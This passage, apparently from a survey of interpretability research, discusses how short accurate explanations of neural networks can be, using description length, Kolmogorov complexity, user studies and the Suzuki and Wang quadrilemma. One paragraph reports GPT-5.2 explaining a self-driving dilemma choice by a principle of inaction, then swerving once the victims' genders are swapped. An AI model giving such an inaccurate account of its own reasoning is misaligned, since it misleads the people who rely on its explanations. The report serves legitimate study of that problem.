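The explanations raised the observers' accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over the models, the gain was 42.8% for questions about diabetes and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. A gain of 100% was impossible because the models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers estimated the highest possible gain for two models. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, the estimate was 77.8%, and the actual gain was 35.6%.

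In about 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

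To test whether any sensible explanation would have helped the observers as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The average gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. The drop was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five families, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

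That may be right, but about nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the explained model's inner workings. The observers probably learned mostly how language models tend to reason about such cases. An explanation can therefore be quite useful for prediction without describing the model's mechanism, just as "it returns the sum" lets someone predict every answer the lookup table gives.

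## What it means for an explanation to be compact

"It returns the sum" covers all 10,000 entries of the lookup table in four words. The table is just as faithful to the program's answers, so the advantage of the four words is that they are compact, meaning short. But there are several ways to measure length, and an explanation that is shorter than another by one measure can be longer by a different one.

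### Four measures of length

Rate-distortion explanation measures compactness by counting the features an explanation names. For explanations made of rules or decision trees, the measure is the number of rules or branches. For example, *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules to approximate networks that predict people's tastes in recipes. It reports the rules' length and their fidelity, meaning how well they match the network. A third measure is the number of bits a description takes under a code that sender and receiver have agreed on. A fourth is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the thing described.

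Two examples show how much these measures can differ. The first is a function that checks whether an odd number of its twenty inputs are on, and the second is a table of random answers for ten inputs.

| Measure | Odd number of twenty inputs | Random table for ten inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Features needed | 20 | 10 |
| Leaves of the smallest decision tree | 1,048,576 | at most 1,024 |
| Bits in a list of all answers | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |
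| Bits in the shortest program | about 64 or fewer | almost certainly over 1,000 |

The random table is simpler by the first three measures and far more complex by the last. In Python, `sum(x)%2` computes the odd-number function in eight characters, or 64 bits. The random table almost certainly has no comparably short program. There are $2^{1024}$ possible tables but fewer than $2^{1000}$ programs shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one table in 16 million has a program that short.

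Kolmogorov complexity matches the intuition that the odd-number function is easy to explain, but it depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes a function's complexity by at most the length of a translator between them. A difference of that size is negligible for a trillion-parameter network but significant for a three-sentence explanation.

The other drawback is that no program can compute the complexity of every object. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. With a few more lines, it could go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. But then a program of little more than 10,000 bits would produce a string that no program under a million bits can produce, which is a contradiction. So although finding a short program proves that an object is simple, failing to find one doesn't prove that it is complex. Likewise, failing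 to find a compact explanation of a network doesn't prove that none exists.

### Counting the corrections

A short explanation with many exceptions may not save anything. The minimum description length principle deals with this by adding the length of an account to the length of the corrections it needs. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, write it as

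$$L(\mathcal{D}) = L(M) + L(\mathcal{D}\mid M),$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data, $M$ is the account, and $L(\mathcal{D}\mid M)$ is the number of bits still needed to recover the data once we have the account. The best account is the one with the smallest total.

Suppose a bank's network decides on loans from ten yes-or-no inputs, so there are 1,024 possible applications. It approves an application if $x_1$ is on, or if $x_2$, $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ are all on. It also approves three exceptions that meet neither condition. We write rules in an alphabet of sixteen symbols (the ten inputs, "and", "or", "not", two brackets and a full stop), so each symbol takes four bits. We then list corrections to the rule, using ten bits to count the applications it gets wrong and ten more to identify each one.

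| Account | Bits for the account | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, just a list of all answers | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| $x_1$ | 8 | 360 | 368 |
| $x_1$ or ($x_2$ and $x_3$ and $x_4$ and $x_5$) | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| the same rule, with the odd cases written into it | 372 | 10 | 382 |

The first rule misses 35 approvals and the second only three, so the second rule's 40 extra bits save 320 bits of corrections. Writing the odd cases into the rule would make the total description longer, because if half the inputs are on in each case, spelling one out takes 27 symbols, or 108 bits, while a correction takes ten bits. The principle therefore separates the pattern from the exceptions, and nobody has to decide beforehand which is which.

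A limit on distortion can lead to a different choice. If errors in 5% of applications are acceptable, $x_1$ alone is the best account, because it takes eight bits and is wrong in only 3.4% of them. Gauderis and colleagues prefer this approach for explaining networks. Ordinary data contain noise, but researchers can check an account against the network itself, so they can set a standard of faithfulness and look for the shortest account that meets it. Either way, someone has to decide how much each error matters, because the three odd cases add 30 bits of corrections whether they are harmless or the result of fraud.

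### Short but hard to understand

A text that repeats "01" a million times is two million characters long, but anyone can understand it at a glance because it has a short description, "01, a million times". The example fits the idea that short things are easier to understand, provided we measure the length of the description rather than the length of the text as written.

A more serious problem for the idea is that a short program can produce output that a reader can't predict. An old recipe for random-looking numbers starts at zero and repeats one step: multiply by 1,103,515,245, add 12,345, and keep the remainder after dividing by $2^{31}$. The first two results are 12,345 and 1,406,932,606. A reader can follow every step and still not know whether the thousandth number is above a billion. The sequence has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, but it looks random to the reader. Gauderis and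 colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which makes them a poor model of people.

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) use Kolmogorov complexity to prove a limit on explanations. They treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be interpretable, since people can read and remember only so much.

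### What the reader already knows

The length of an explanation also depends on who is reading it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Nine arbitrary letters take about 42 bits to encode, but a reader who knows 128 three-letter abbreviations can encode three of them in 21 bits.

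Specialists shorten their explanations in the same way. Suppose $x_2$ to $x_5$ in the bank example stand for four documents, and the bank's staff call an application "complete" when it includes all four. Adding a seventeenth symbol for this word raises the length of each symbol to five bits, but the rule "$x_1$ or complete" takes only 20 bits instead of 48. A newcomer also needs the definition, which takes another 40 bits, so for them the specialist's version is longer than the original. Defining the word starts to save bits if the explanation uses it again.

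A description length is only meaningful if the sender and receiver settle their code before seeing the network. Otherwise, they could agree on a single word that stands for the whole network and explain it with that word. Mencattini and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the rate, which is reasonable if the same dictionary is used for millions of activations. But a person who wants to understand the activations still has to learn what the dictionary's entries mean.

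*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) concludes that no explanation is best for everyone, because the best one depends on the reader's concepts and goals. For instance, a rough explanation may be enough to steer a model but not to guarantee that it is safe.

### Is understanding a kind of compression?

Some philosophers think understanding consists in compression. *Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) argues that to understand something is to have a compact representation of it from which one can generate the information one needs. For example, a person with a pendulum's equation of motion and starting position can work out where it was at any moment, using much less material than a table of 10,000 measurements, which gives its position only at the moments measured.

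Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that understanding and compression are closely related, but object that a zip file doesn't obviously provide more understanding than the original file. Wilkenfeld's account has a good answer, which is that nobody can generate information from a zip file in their head. But this means that much of the account depends on what the person can do with the representation, which we can't determine from its length.

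Another objection is that people can use a short formula without knowing why it works. A student may correctly predict a pendulum's period from its length and the strength of gravity but have no idea why the weight of the bob makes no difference. A defender of the compression view can reply that the laws of motion compress far more than the formula does, because they also cover springs and falling stones. On this view, the student understands pendulums a little and would understand them better by learning the laws.

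Others emphasise how the parts of a subject are connected. Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, tries to combine this idea with compression by proposing that the content of understanding has the form of a compressible graph.

### Experiments with readers

Experiments can test whether shorter explanations help people predict what a model will do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and only some participants saw the weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed.

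In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw two weights were best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw all eight weights, a complete and perfectly faithful explanation, were worst, behind even those who saw none. A second experiment with 750 people gave the same result.

The model added \$350,000 per bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights also corrected this mistake less than people who didn't. In the fourth experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

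Lage and colleagues tested which kinds of length matter in an explanation. They made up rules about which meals and medicines suit aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether a change in the circumstances would affect it. The researchers recruited 150 people for each of six experiments and kept between 52 and 70 in each, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions.

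| Change to the explanation | Effect on the time for a correct answer |
|---|---|
| one more line | about 1 second longer |
| one more term in each line's output | about 2 seconds longer |
| one more concept to learn | about 6 seconds longer |
| one more repetition of the input conditions | no significant effect |

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed. The comparison between lines and concepts isn't quite fair, since participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. Still, the results suggest that counting lines or words misses much of what makes an explanation hard.

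People in the study also answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out inside the rules than when it had a name and a separate definition. Each named concept came up twice, which was enough for a name to save bits in the bank example. So a code that saves bits can slow the reader down, at least while the names are new. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

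The form of an explanation can matter more than its length. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict a small network's classifications of wines or mushrooms. Participants learned from a decision tree, a list of weights or both. Varying the complexity of the explanations had no significant effect. On mushrooms, people who could see the tree were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights and 50% for guessing. On wines, people working from memory did better with the weights (72.3%) than with the tree (63.9%). The researchers think the results differ partly because a weighted sum suits linear data, and the mushroom data are less linear.

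Trees were also harder to remember. When the researchers took the explanation away, accuracy on mushrooms fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for people who had learned from the tree, but didn't change significantly for people who had learned from the weights. An explanation that people can consult each time can therefore take a different form from one they have to memorise.

A faithful explanation doesn't guarantee that people can predict the model. In the user study of *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), only some participants became good at predicting the model, even with fully correct explanations. Making the explanations moderately less correct lowered accuracy, and further errors made little difference. The paper also describes prediction as only one part of understanding a model.

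### Do complex models need longer explanations?

Mayrhuber, Hu and Winkler (2026), in *Evolving Explanations*, tested this on formulas fitted to data, each with 3 to 17 elements such as variables and operators. One copy of the language model Llama 3 described a formula in words, and another copy tried to reconstruct the formula from the description. If the two formulas gave different results on 200 test inputs, the first copy described the formula again at the next of five levels of detail, which ranged from a general trend to a full account of every term.

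This worked in 84% of 250 runs, usually at one of the two lowest levels of detail. Larger formulas tended to need more detail, but the correlation was only 0.28, so formula size accounts for about 8% of the variation. On four of the five datasets, the level needed varied more between repeated attempts at the same formula than between formulas.

This is weak evidence about explanations for people, because no person read any of them. The five levels are also a rough measure of length. The second level requires only each term and the direction of its effect. That isn't enough to recover a formula's numerical coefficients, so some successful descriptions presumably contained more than the level required. And a formula with 17 elements is tiny compared with a neural network.

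### The cost of matching human concepts

Gauderis and colleagues try to include the reader in the description length. They treat a model as a diagram of parts joined by wires, and split the cost of explaining it into two:

$$L(M, I) = L^{\text{rep}}(M) + L^{\text{int}}(M, I)$$

The structural cost, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and each part. The interpretation, $I$, matches the parts' functions to human concepts, and the interpretation cost, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the number of bits needed for this matching. The paper proves that the sum of the two costs is at least the length of the shortest description of the resulting explanation.

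In one example, a classifier takes 64 features and gives scores to two animals and two colours. Describing its structure takes 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each part or wire.

| Description of the classifier | Parts and wires | Weights | Structural cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| one block from all inputs to all outputs | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| separate animal and colour parts that share an earlier step | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
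| the same, but the colour part uses only its own 32 inputs | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The last step removes a connection that the colour part didn't need, which saves 80 bits and separates the two tasks. This improves the explanation as long as matching the new parts with human concepts takes no more than 80 extra bits. Gauderis and colleagues call this the parsimony criterion. They assume here that separating colours from animals doesn't increase the number of bits needed for matching, which is plausible.

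Nobody knows how to measure the interpretation cost for a real network, and Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that it is subjective. They prove that a structurally shorter description is always a better explanation if the code gives shorter descriptions to whatever people find easier to interpret. But constructing such a code requires knowing what people find easier to interpret. Experiments like those of Lage and colleagues could supply some of this knowledge, though the rules in those experiments were far simpler than the parts of a neural network.

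### Explanatory optimism

Interpreting a network might also be impossible, if it uses concepts that people cannot grasp however long the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these alien concepts, as distinct from unfamiliar concepts that people could learn with effort and a good explanation. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts don't matter much. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't define.

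Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that the principle is true, but they think interpretability research can't succeed unless at least its weak form is true. They compare the principle to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. This comparison gives only limited support, because simulating something isn't the same as understanding it. A person with enough paper could carry out every step of the random-number recipe, or of a neural network, without understanding either.

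Evidence against the principle would be a concept that strongly affects a model's behaviour but that people can't learn to recognise or use, even with good teaching and plenty of time. A polysemantic feature wouldn't be enough, because a better method might separate its meanings. Failing to understand something may only mean that nobody has found the right explanation yet, just as failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. Refuting the weak form would also require showing that such concepts account for a large share of a model's important behaviour, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave open how to measure that share.

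## How short an accurate account of a whole model can be

Even if people could learn every concept a network uses, they would have limited time to read about it. Suzuki and Wang estimate that someone reading day and night for a year, at a typical speed of 238 words a minute, would get through about four billion bits of text. A small language model with seven billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 28 billion bits, or seven years of such reading. The weights are a perfectly accurate account of what the model computes, so the question is how much shorter an account can be before it becomes seriously wrong.

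A trained network is one fixed object, not a random source, so Kolmogorov complexity takes the place of Shannon's function here. Let $f$ be the model's input-output function and $g$ an account of it, complete enough for a computer to work out an answer to any input. If $K(g)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $g$, and $E(f,g)$ is the error, then the shortest account with an error of at most $\delta$ has length

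$$R_f(\delta)=\min\{K(g) : E(f,g)\le\delta\}.$$

When $\delta$ is zero and every input counts, this length is $K(f)$. Otherwise, it depends heavily on whether the error is the largest gap between $f$ and $g$ on any input or the average gap over expected inputs.

### A shorter account is wrong somewhere

The complexity gap theorem is the simplest limit. If $K(g)<K(f)$, then $g$ gives a different answer from $f$ on at least one input. To prove it, suppose $g$ gave the same answer as $f$ on every input. The shortest program for $g$ would then also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ would be at most $K(g)$, which contradicts the assumption.

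The theorem holds for every model and every kind of account, but it guarantees only that there is at least one error. Suppose a network with twenty on-or-off inputs outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise, except for one arbitrary combination, where it gives the opposite answer. Naming the exception takes 20 bits. An account that leaves it out is 20 bits shorter and still right for 1,048,575 of the 1,048,576 combinations.

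We can also work out how many errors a larger shortfall forces. Any account becomes exact if we add a list of the inputs it gets wrong. If a yes-or-no account is wrong on $m$ of $N$ inputs, there are $\binom{N}{m}$ possible lists, so

$$K(f)\le K(g)+\log_2\binom{N}{m}+\text{a few bits to state } m \text{ and combine the parts}.$$

With twenty inputs, an account 1,000 bits shorter than $K(f)$ must be wrong on roughly 65 combinations, or 0.006% of them.

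For larger input spaces, the share is negligible. There are about $10^{236}$ possible pictures made of 784 black or white pixels. A network might answer "yes" to 1.3 billion arbitrary pictures and "no" to all the others. An exact account of this network takes about a trillion bits, because it has to identify each "yes" picture. Yet the short account "it always answers no" is wrong so rarely that nobody testing the network on random pictures would ever find a mistake. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a high $K(f)$ about how accurate a short account can be.

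### Functions without a pattern

A short account must make many more errors if the function has no regularity to exploit. The extreme case is a table of random answers. With twenty yes-or-no inputs, the table amounts to 1,048,576 fair coin flips, so the formula for coin flips, $1-H(D)$ bits per flip, gives the length an account needs for each level of accuracy.

| Answers the account gets right | Bits needed (approximate) |
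|---|---|
| 50% | almost none |
| 60% | 30,000 |
| 75% | 198,000 |
| 90% | 557,000 |
| 99% | 964,000 |
| 100% | 1,049,000 |

The formula describes an average over random tables, but a counting argument extends it to nearly every individual table. Fewer than $2^k$ programs are shorter than $k$ bits, and each program matches 75% or more of the answers in at most $2^{0.811N}$ of the $2^N$ possible tables. If $k$ is 20 bits below the length the formula gives, fewer than one random table in a million has an account shorter than $k$ bits that is at least 75% accurate. Lengths close to 198,000 bits are achievable, because Shannon's theorem guarantees suitable codes and a short program can find one by brute force. The search time doesn't matter because Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program runs.

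An account much shorter than the table can therefore approximate a random function. An error of at least a quarter is unavoidable only up to about 19% of the table's length. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of coin flips strays from one half, gives nearly the same figure, 18%.

Accuracy can also improve abruptly as the account gets longer. Suppose a function has 1,000 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of the inputs in some arbitrary subset are on. Naming the subset takes 1,000 bits, so an account slightly longer than that can be exact. Two such functions with different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so, by Parseval's identity, no single account can match more than 25 of these functions on at least 60% of inputs. Programs shorter than 980 bits can therefore reach 60% accuracy for at most about one subset in 42,000, even though guessing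 already gives 50%.

A trained network can't be a random lookup table over its whole input space. For images of 784 black or white pixels, the table would have about $10^{236}$ entries, while a network with a million 16-bit parameters can be described completely in about 16 million bits. Networks of that design can produce at most $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ different sets of answers, so they can't match every possible labelling of more than 16 million images. Such a network could still behave like a random table on a small set of inputs, such as training examples it has memorised.

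### Inputs that never occur

When the model's answers are yes or no, the worst-case error is either 0 or 1, so any limit below 1 requires the account to match the model on every input. Average error is a less strict measure, and it can even be zero for an account far shorter than $K(f)$.

Suppose the first two of a network's twenty inputs always agree in the data. The network outputs $x_1$ when they agree and an entry from a random table when they disagree. They disagree in half of all possible combinations, so an exact account takes about 524,000 bits. But "the output is $x_1$" takes only a few bits and is right in every case that occurs. This is consistent with the complexity gap theorem, because all the errors are on combinations that have probability zero.

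The short account is enough to predict the network's ordinary decisions. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two sensors and one sensor breaks, the account becomes worthless, and it contains no warning of this. We can't measure how much this matters by averaging over past data, because those data include no broken sensors.

If every input has some chance of occurring, a shorter account must have a positive average error, but that error may be tiny, as it is for the network that outputs "yes" for 1.3 billion pictures.

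### One region or the whole input space

A local account can be shorter than a global one because it only has to be right in a chosen region. With the same limit on the worst-case error, it never needs more bits, since any global account that meets the limit also meets it in every region.

An account of a model's behaviour near one input often needs far fewer bits than an account of the whole model. In the random table with twenty inputs, the answers for one combination and the twenty others that differ from it in a single place take 21 bits, compared with more than a million for the whole table. But covering every combination would take at least 49,933 such neighbourhoods, and their answers would total more than a million bits, so collecting local accounts saves nothing when the function has no pattern.

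When there is a pattern, a global account can be much shorter than the collection of local accounts. The eight characters `sum(x)%2` describe the odd-number function in every neighbourhood. They are also a short account of any single neighbourhood, because a local account here can be any program, not only a list of inputs to hold fixed.

### Smooth functions

Many models take numbers as inputs and change their output gradually. Suppose that a function has $d$ inputs between 0 and 1, an output between 0 and 1, and a limit $L$ on its steepness, so that

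$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

for any two inputs $x$ and $y$. We can always build an account of such a function from a grid:

1. Cut the range of each input into $m$ equal parts, which divides the input space into $m^d$ cells.
2. Record the function's value at the centre of each cell, and use it as the answer for the entire cell.
3. The corners of a cell are $\sqrt d/(2m)$ from its centre, so the answer is off by at most $L\sqrt d/(2m)$.
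4. To keep the error within $\delta$, choose $m$ to be at least $L\sqrt d/(2\delta)$.

With $L=1$ and an error of 0.1, two inputs require eight parts each, which makes 64 cells. Ten inputs require 16 parts each, which makes about $10^{12}$ cells. Recording each value takes six to nine bits, because rounding uses a little of the permitted error.

| Inputs | Cells | Bits in the grid account | Minimum bits for the hardest function |
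|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 384 | 16 |
| 5 | 248,832 | 1.7 million | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1.1 trillion | 9.9 trillion | 1,048,576 |

The grid shows that an account of this length exists, but a shorter one may exist too. For example, a constant function satisfies the steepness condition for every $L$, and a few bits are enough to describe it, however many inputs it has. So no formula using only $L$, $d$ and $\delta$ can give a useful minimum length for every smooth function.

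Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov proved in 1959 that, for a fixed number of inputs, the minimum length of an accurate account of the hardest function in the class grows in proportion to $(L/\delta)^d$. A simple version of the argument gives the last column of the table. If we divide the input space of a flat function into $m^d$ cells and put either a bump or a dent of height $L/(2m)$ in the middle of each, we can make $2^{m^d}$ different functions. Any two of them differ by $L/m$ at the centre of some cell, so if $2\delta$ is less than $L/m$, no account is accurate enough for both. Each function therefore needs its own account. There are fewer than $2^{m^d}$ descriptions shorter than $m^d$ bits, so at least one function needs an account of $m^d$ bits or more. For $L=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the largest $m$ that works is 4.

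The two bounds are far apart, but both grow exponentially with the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, describing the hardest function takes at least $10^{472}$ bits. No existing network computes anything so complicated, because its weights would be a shorter account. The bounds show how little we learn from smoothness alone, but they don't show that any particular network is hard to describe.

A local account can be much shorter than a global one. If $L=1$, the output stays within 0.1 of its current value when the input moves by at most 0.1, so one number is a sufficient local account, however many inputs there are. The global grid for ten inputs has a trillion numbers. But the local account stays this short only if the region is small. Once one number is no longer enough, doubling the region's width can multiply the number of cells by 1,024 with ten inputs.

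Real data can also make a global account much shorter. Suppose the ten inputs are five identical readings of one quantity and five of another. The data then fall in only 16 × 16 = 256 of the trillion cells, and the account shrinks to about 2,300 bits. Its length therefore depends more on the number of ways the data vary than on the number of inputs. This gives some hope for images, since photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. The length still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that remain.

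### Four conditions that can't all hold

Suzuki and Wang prove an inequality that, unlike these bounds, takes into account how well the model performs its task. They conclude from it that four conditions can't all hold at once: the environment is complex, the model performs well, the explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call this a quadrilemma. The inequality uses the explanation's shortness as a proxy for interpretability.

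In a talk on the result, Suzuki and Wang give simple cases in which three of the conditions hold and one fails:

| Case | Condition that fails |
|---|---|
| A chatbot answers every question with "I am an AI" | good performance |
| The task is to repeat the user's words | complex environment |
| The explanation consists of the source code and the weights | interpretability |
| The explanation is a local approximation, as in LIME | complete faithfulness |

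Their inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[b\,|e_X|+2\log_2(b\,|e_X|+1)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[C(Y\mid X)\big]+c,$$

where $X$ is a random input from the environment and $Y$ is a correct output for it. The terms are as follows:

- **Performance.** $Q(Y\mid X)$ is the probability that the model produces $Y$ when it receives $X$. The term $-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)$, the logarithm of the model's perplexity, is 0 when the model is certain to produce $Y$ and 3 bits when the probability is 1/8. Lower values mean better performance.
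- **Explanation length.** $e_X$ is an explanation of what the model does with the input $X$. It has $|e_X|$ characters of at most $b$ bits each (7 for plain English text). The logarithm adds a small cost for marking where the explanation ends.
- **Complexity of the environment.** $C(Y\mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $Y$ when it is given $X$.
- **The constant.** $c$ depends on the programming language and on the program that reads explanations, but not on the model or the task. In the proof it is negative, which weakens the inequality.

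The definition of $e_X$ requires the explanation to be completely faithful. A fixed program must be able to use the explanation to compute the probability of every possible output to any precision.

In the proof, the explanation is part of a message to a receiver who knows $X$ and wants to recover $Y$. The explanation gives the probability that the model produces each output. A standard code assigns shorter code words to likelier outputs, so it can identify $Y$ in about $-\log_2 Q(Y\mid X)$ bits. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder together form a program that produces $Y$ from $X$, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest such program.

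### Short answers and long ones

The inequality barely constrains explanations of a yes-or-no classifier. A program that prints "yes" or "no" is a few bits long, whatever the input, so $C(Y\mid X)$ is tiny and even an empty explanation can satisfy the inequality. This holds for a medical classifier with a trillion parameters too. With 1,000 possible labels, $C(Y\mid X)$ rises by only about ten bits, which the constant can easily cancel.

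The inequality does not require a long explanation even for a classifier that looks up its answers in a random table, although a global account of that classifier takes more than a million bits. This is because the inequality deals with one output at a time. To derive the million-bit requirement, we have to apply it to a system that receives all 1,048,576 combinations at once and returns the whole list of answers. $C(Y\mid X)$ is then about a million bits. If the system gets every answer right, its performance term is zero and the explanation must be about a million bits long.

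Text has longer outputs, so the inequality can require a longer explanation. But a program can always contain the output word for word, so $C(Y\mid X)$ is never much larger than the output itself. For a 300-word answer, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than about 10,000 bits, which anyone who can read the answer can also read. Suzuki and Wang point out that a global explanation must be at least as long as any local one, apart from a constant. This extends the result to global explanations, but it still requires no more than the length of the longest output.

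A model that produces very long outputs can need a very long explanation. Suppose a model can recite a directory of a million arbitrary ten-digit telephone numbers without a mistake. The numbers take 33 million bits, and a completely faithful explanation has to include them in some form. Reading them would take a person about three days. Nobody could remember them all, because the record for memorising digits of pi, which Suzuki and Wang use as a measure of human memory, is 70,000 digits, or 7,000 telephone numbers.

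Yet the description "It recites the directory" explains nearly everything a person would want to know about this model, even though it leaves out 33 million bits. An accurate account is long because of the facts the model has stored, and the inequality doesn't distinguish those facts from how the model uses them. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application.

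The framework can also cover a model's inner workings if we add its internal states to its output. The output then becomes enormous, so the explanation may need to be much longer. But it never has to be much longer than the network's own code and weights, since these are enough to compute every internal state from the input.

### Randomness in the output

A chatbot can word a good answer in thousands of ways. Specifying the particular wording takes extra bits, which raises $C(Y\mid X)$, but the explanation doesn't get longer because the performance term rises by about the same amount.

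Suppose the task is to produce 1,000 fair coin flips. The shortest program for a typical sequence is about 1,000 bits long. The best possible model gives every sequence a probability of $2^{-1000}$, so its performance term is also 1,000 bits. "It flips a fair coin 1,000 times" is a short and completely faithful explanation, and the inequality holds. The environment is complex by Suzuki and Wang's measure and no model could do better, so all four conditions seem to hold. Their result excludes this case only because they define good performance as a low performance term, not as the lowest the task allows.

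The performance term can't fall below the entropy of the correct output given the input, which is the uncertainty left for someone who knows the true probabilities. The inequality requires a long explanation only if $C(Y\mid X)$ is well above this entropy on average. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that replacing their measure of complexity with the entropy would leave no limit on the explanation.

Their Proposition 7 shows that the difference can be as large as we like. In its example task, the only correct output is one fixed string with no pattern. The entropy is zero because the answer never varies, but the shortest program has to contain the string. A model that always succeeds must reproduce the string, so a completely faithful explanation has to contain it too. This proves that such tasks exist, but holding a conversation is very different from producing one patternless string.

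If we repeat the coding argument with the true probabilities instead of the model's, we find that $C(Y\mid X)$ exceeds the entropy, on average, by at most roughly the length of the shortest program for those probabilities. So the inequality requires long explanations only for tasks whose rules take a long time to state. Conversation may well be such a task, since it involves names, dates, spellings and idioms that no short program could compute from the question.

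Suzuki and Wang treat this as a hypothesis. Their evidence is that nobody produced a program that wrote text well before large language models. They don't expect anyone to calculate the complexity of a real environment. The hypothesis seems likely, but a history of failed attempts is weak evidence for it.

Suzuki and Wang show why we can't measure the complexity of the environment by the length of its rule instead of averaging over individual outputs. We can take a simple set of probabilities for the outputs and move a tiny amount of probability from a common output to an obscure one whose name takes a million bits. The new rule then takes about a million bits to state, because anyone who had it could find the obscure output by comparing it with the old rule. But a model that follows the old rule has a short explanation and performs almost as well as one that follows the new rule. As with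 the complexity gap theorem, we can infer little from the length of the exact rule about how well a shorter one can do.

### Explanations that are nearly faithful

The inequality covers only completely faithful explanations, and Suzuki and Wang leave the rest to future work. If a model outputs "yes" with a probability of 0.9312, an explanation that gives the probability as 93% isn't completely faithful. The theorem by itself therefore doesn't rule out a short explanation that is always right to within one percentage point.

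For some tasks, the same inequality rules out an approximate explanation much shorter than the exact one. An approximate explanation that assigns probabilities to outputs is itself a model, and it describes its own probabilities exactly, so the inequality applies to it too. Any bits it lacks reappear as worse predictions of the correct output. In the directory example, the real model recites the right numbers with certainty. An explanation correct to within one percentage point would have to give the entire recital a probability of at least 99%, so its performance would be worse by less than a fiftieth of a bit. It would therefore need to be about as long as the exact explanation. The vaguer "it recites the directory" is short because it doesn't predict the numbers.

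Suzuki and Wang's other stated limitation is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. They note that current models reuse the same parameters many times, so the amount of computation is large even compared with the number of parameters. A limit on running time could raise the minimum length but not lower it, because any explanation that works within the limit also works without it. The increase could be huge. For example, the rules of chess and an instruction to search every line of play to the end give a complete account of perfect chess on one page, but no person or computer could use it to choose a move.

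## Explaining activations with sparse features and with sentences

A single activation is much smaller than a whole model, with perhaps a few thousand numbers, but it is still hard to interpret because the individual numbers tend to be polysemantic. Researchers therefore rewrite activations in terms that people might understand. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation into a short list of entries from a learned dictionary, and a natural language autoencoder turns it into a few paragraphs of English. Each method has a second component that approximately reconstructs the activation from the description, so both are lossy codes whose distortion we can measure.

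### A sparse autoencoder as a code

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that turns most of the results into zeros. The output is the code $z$, which has one number for each dictionary entry. An entry is a vector as long as $x$. The decoder multiplies each entry by its number in the code and adds up the results:

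$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Mencattini and colleagues write the training objective as

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{S}(z)\big].$$

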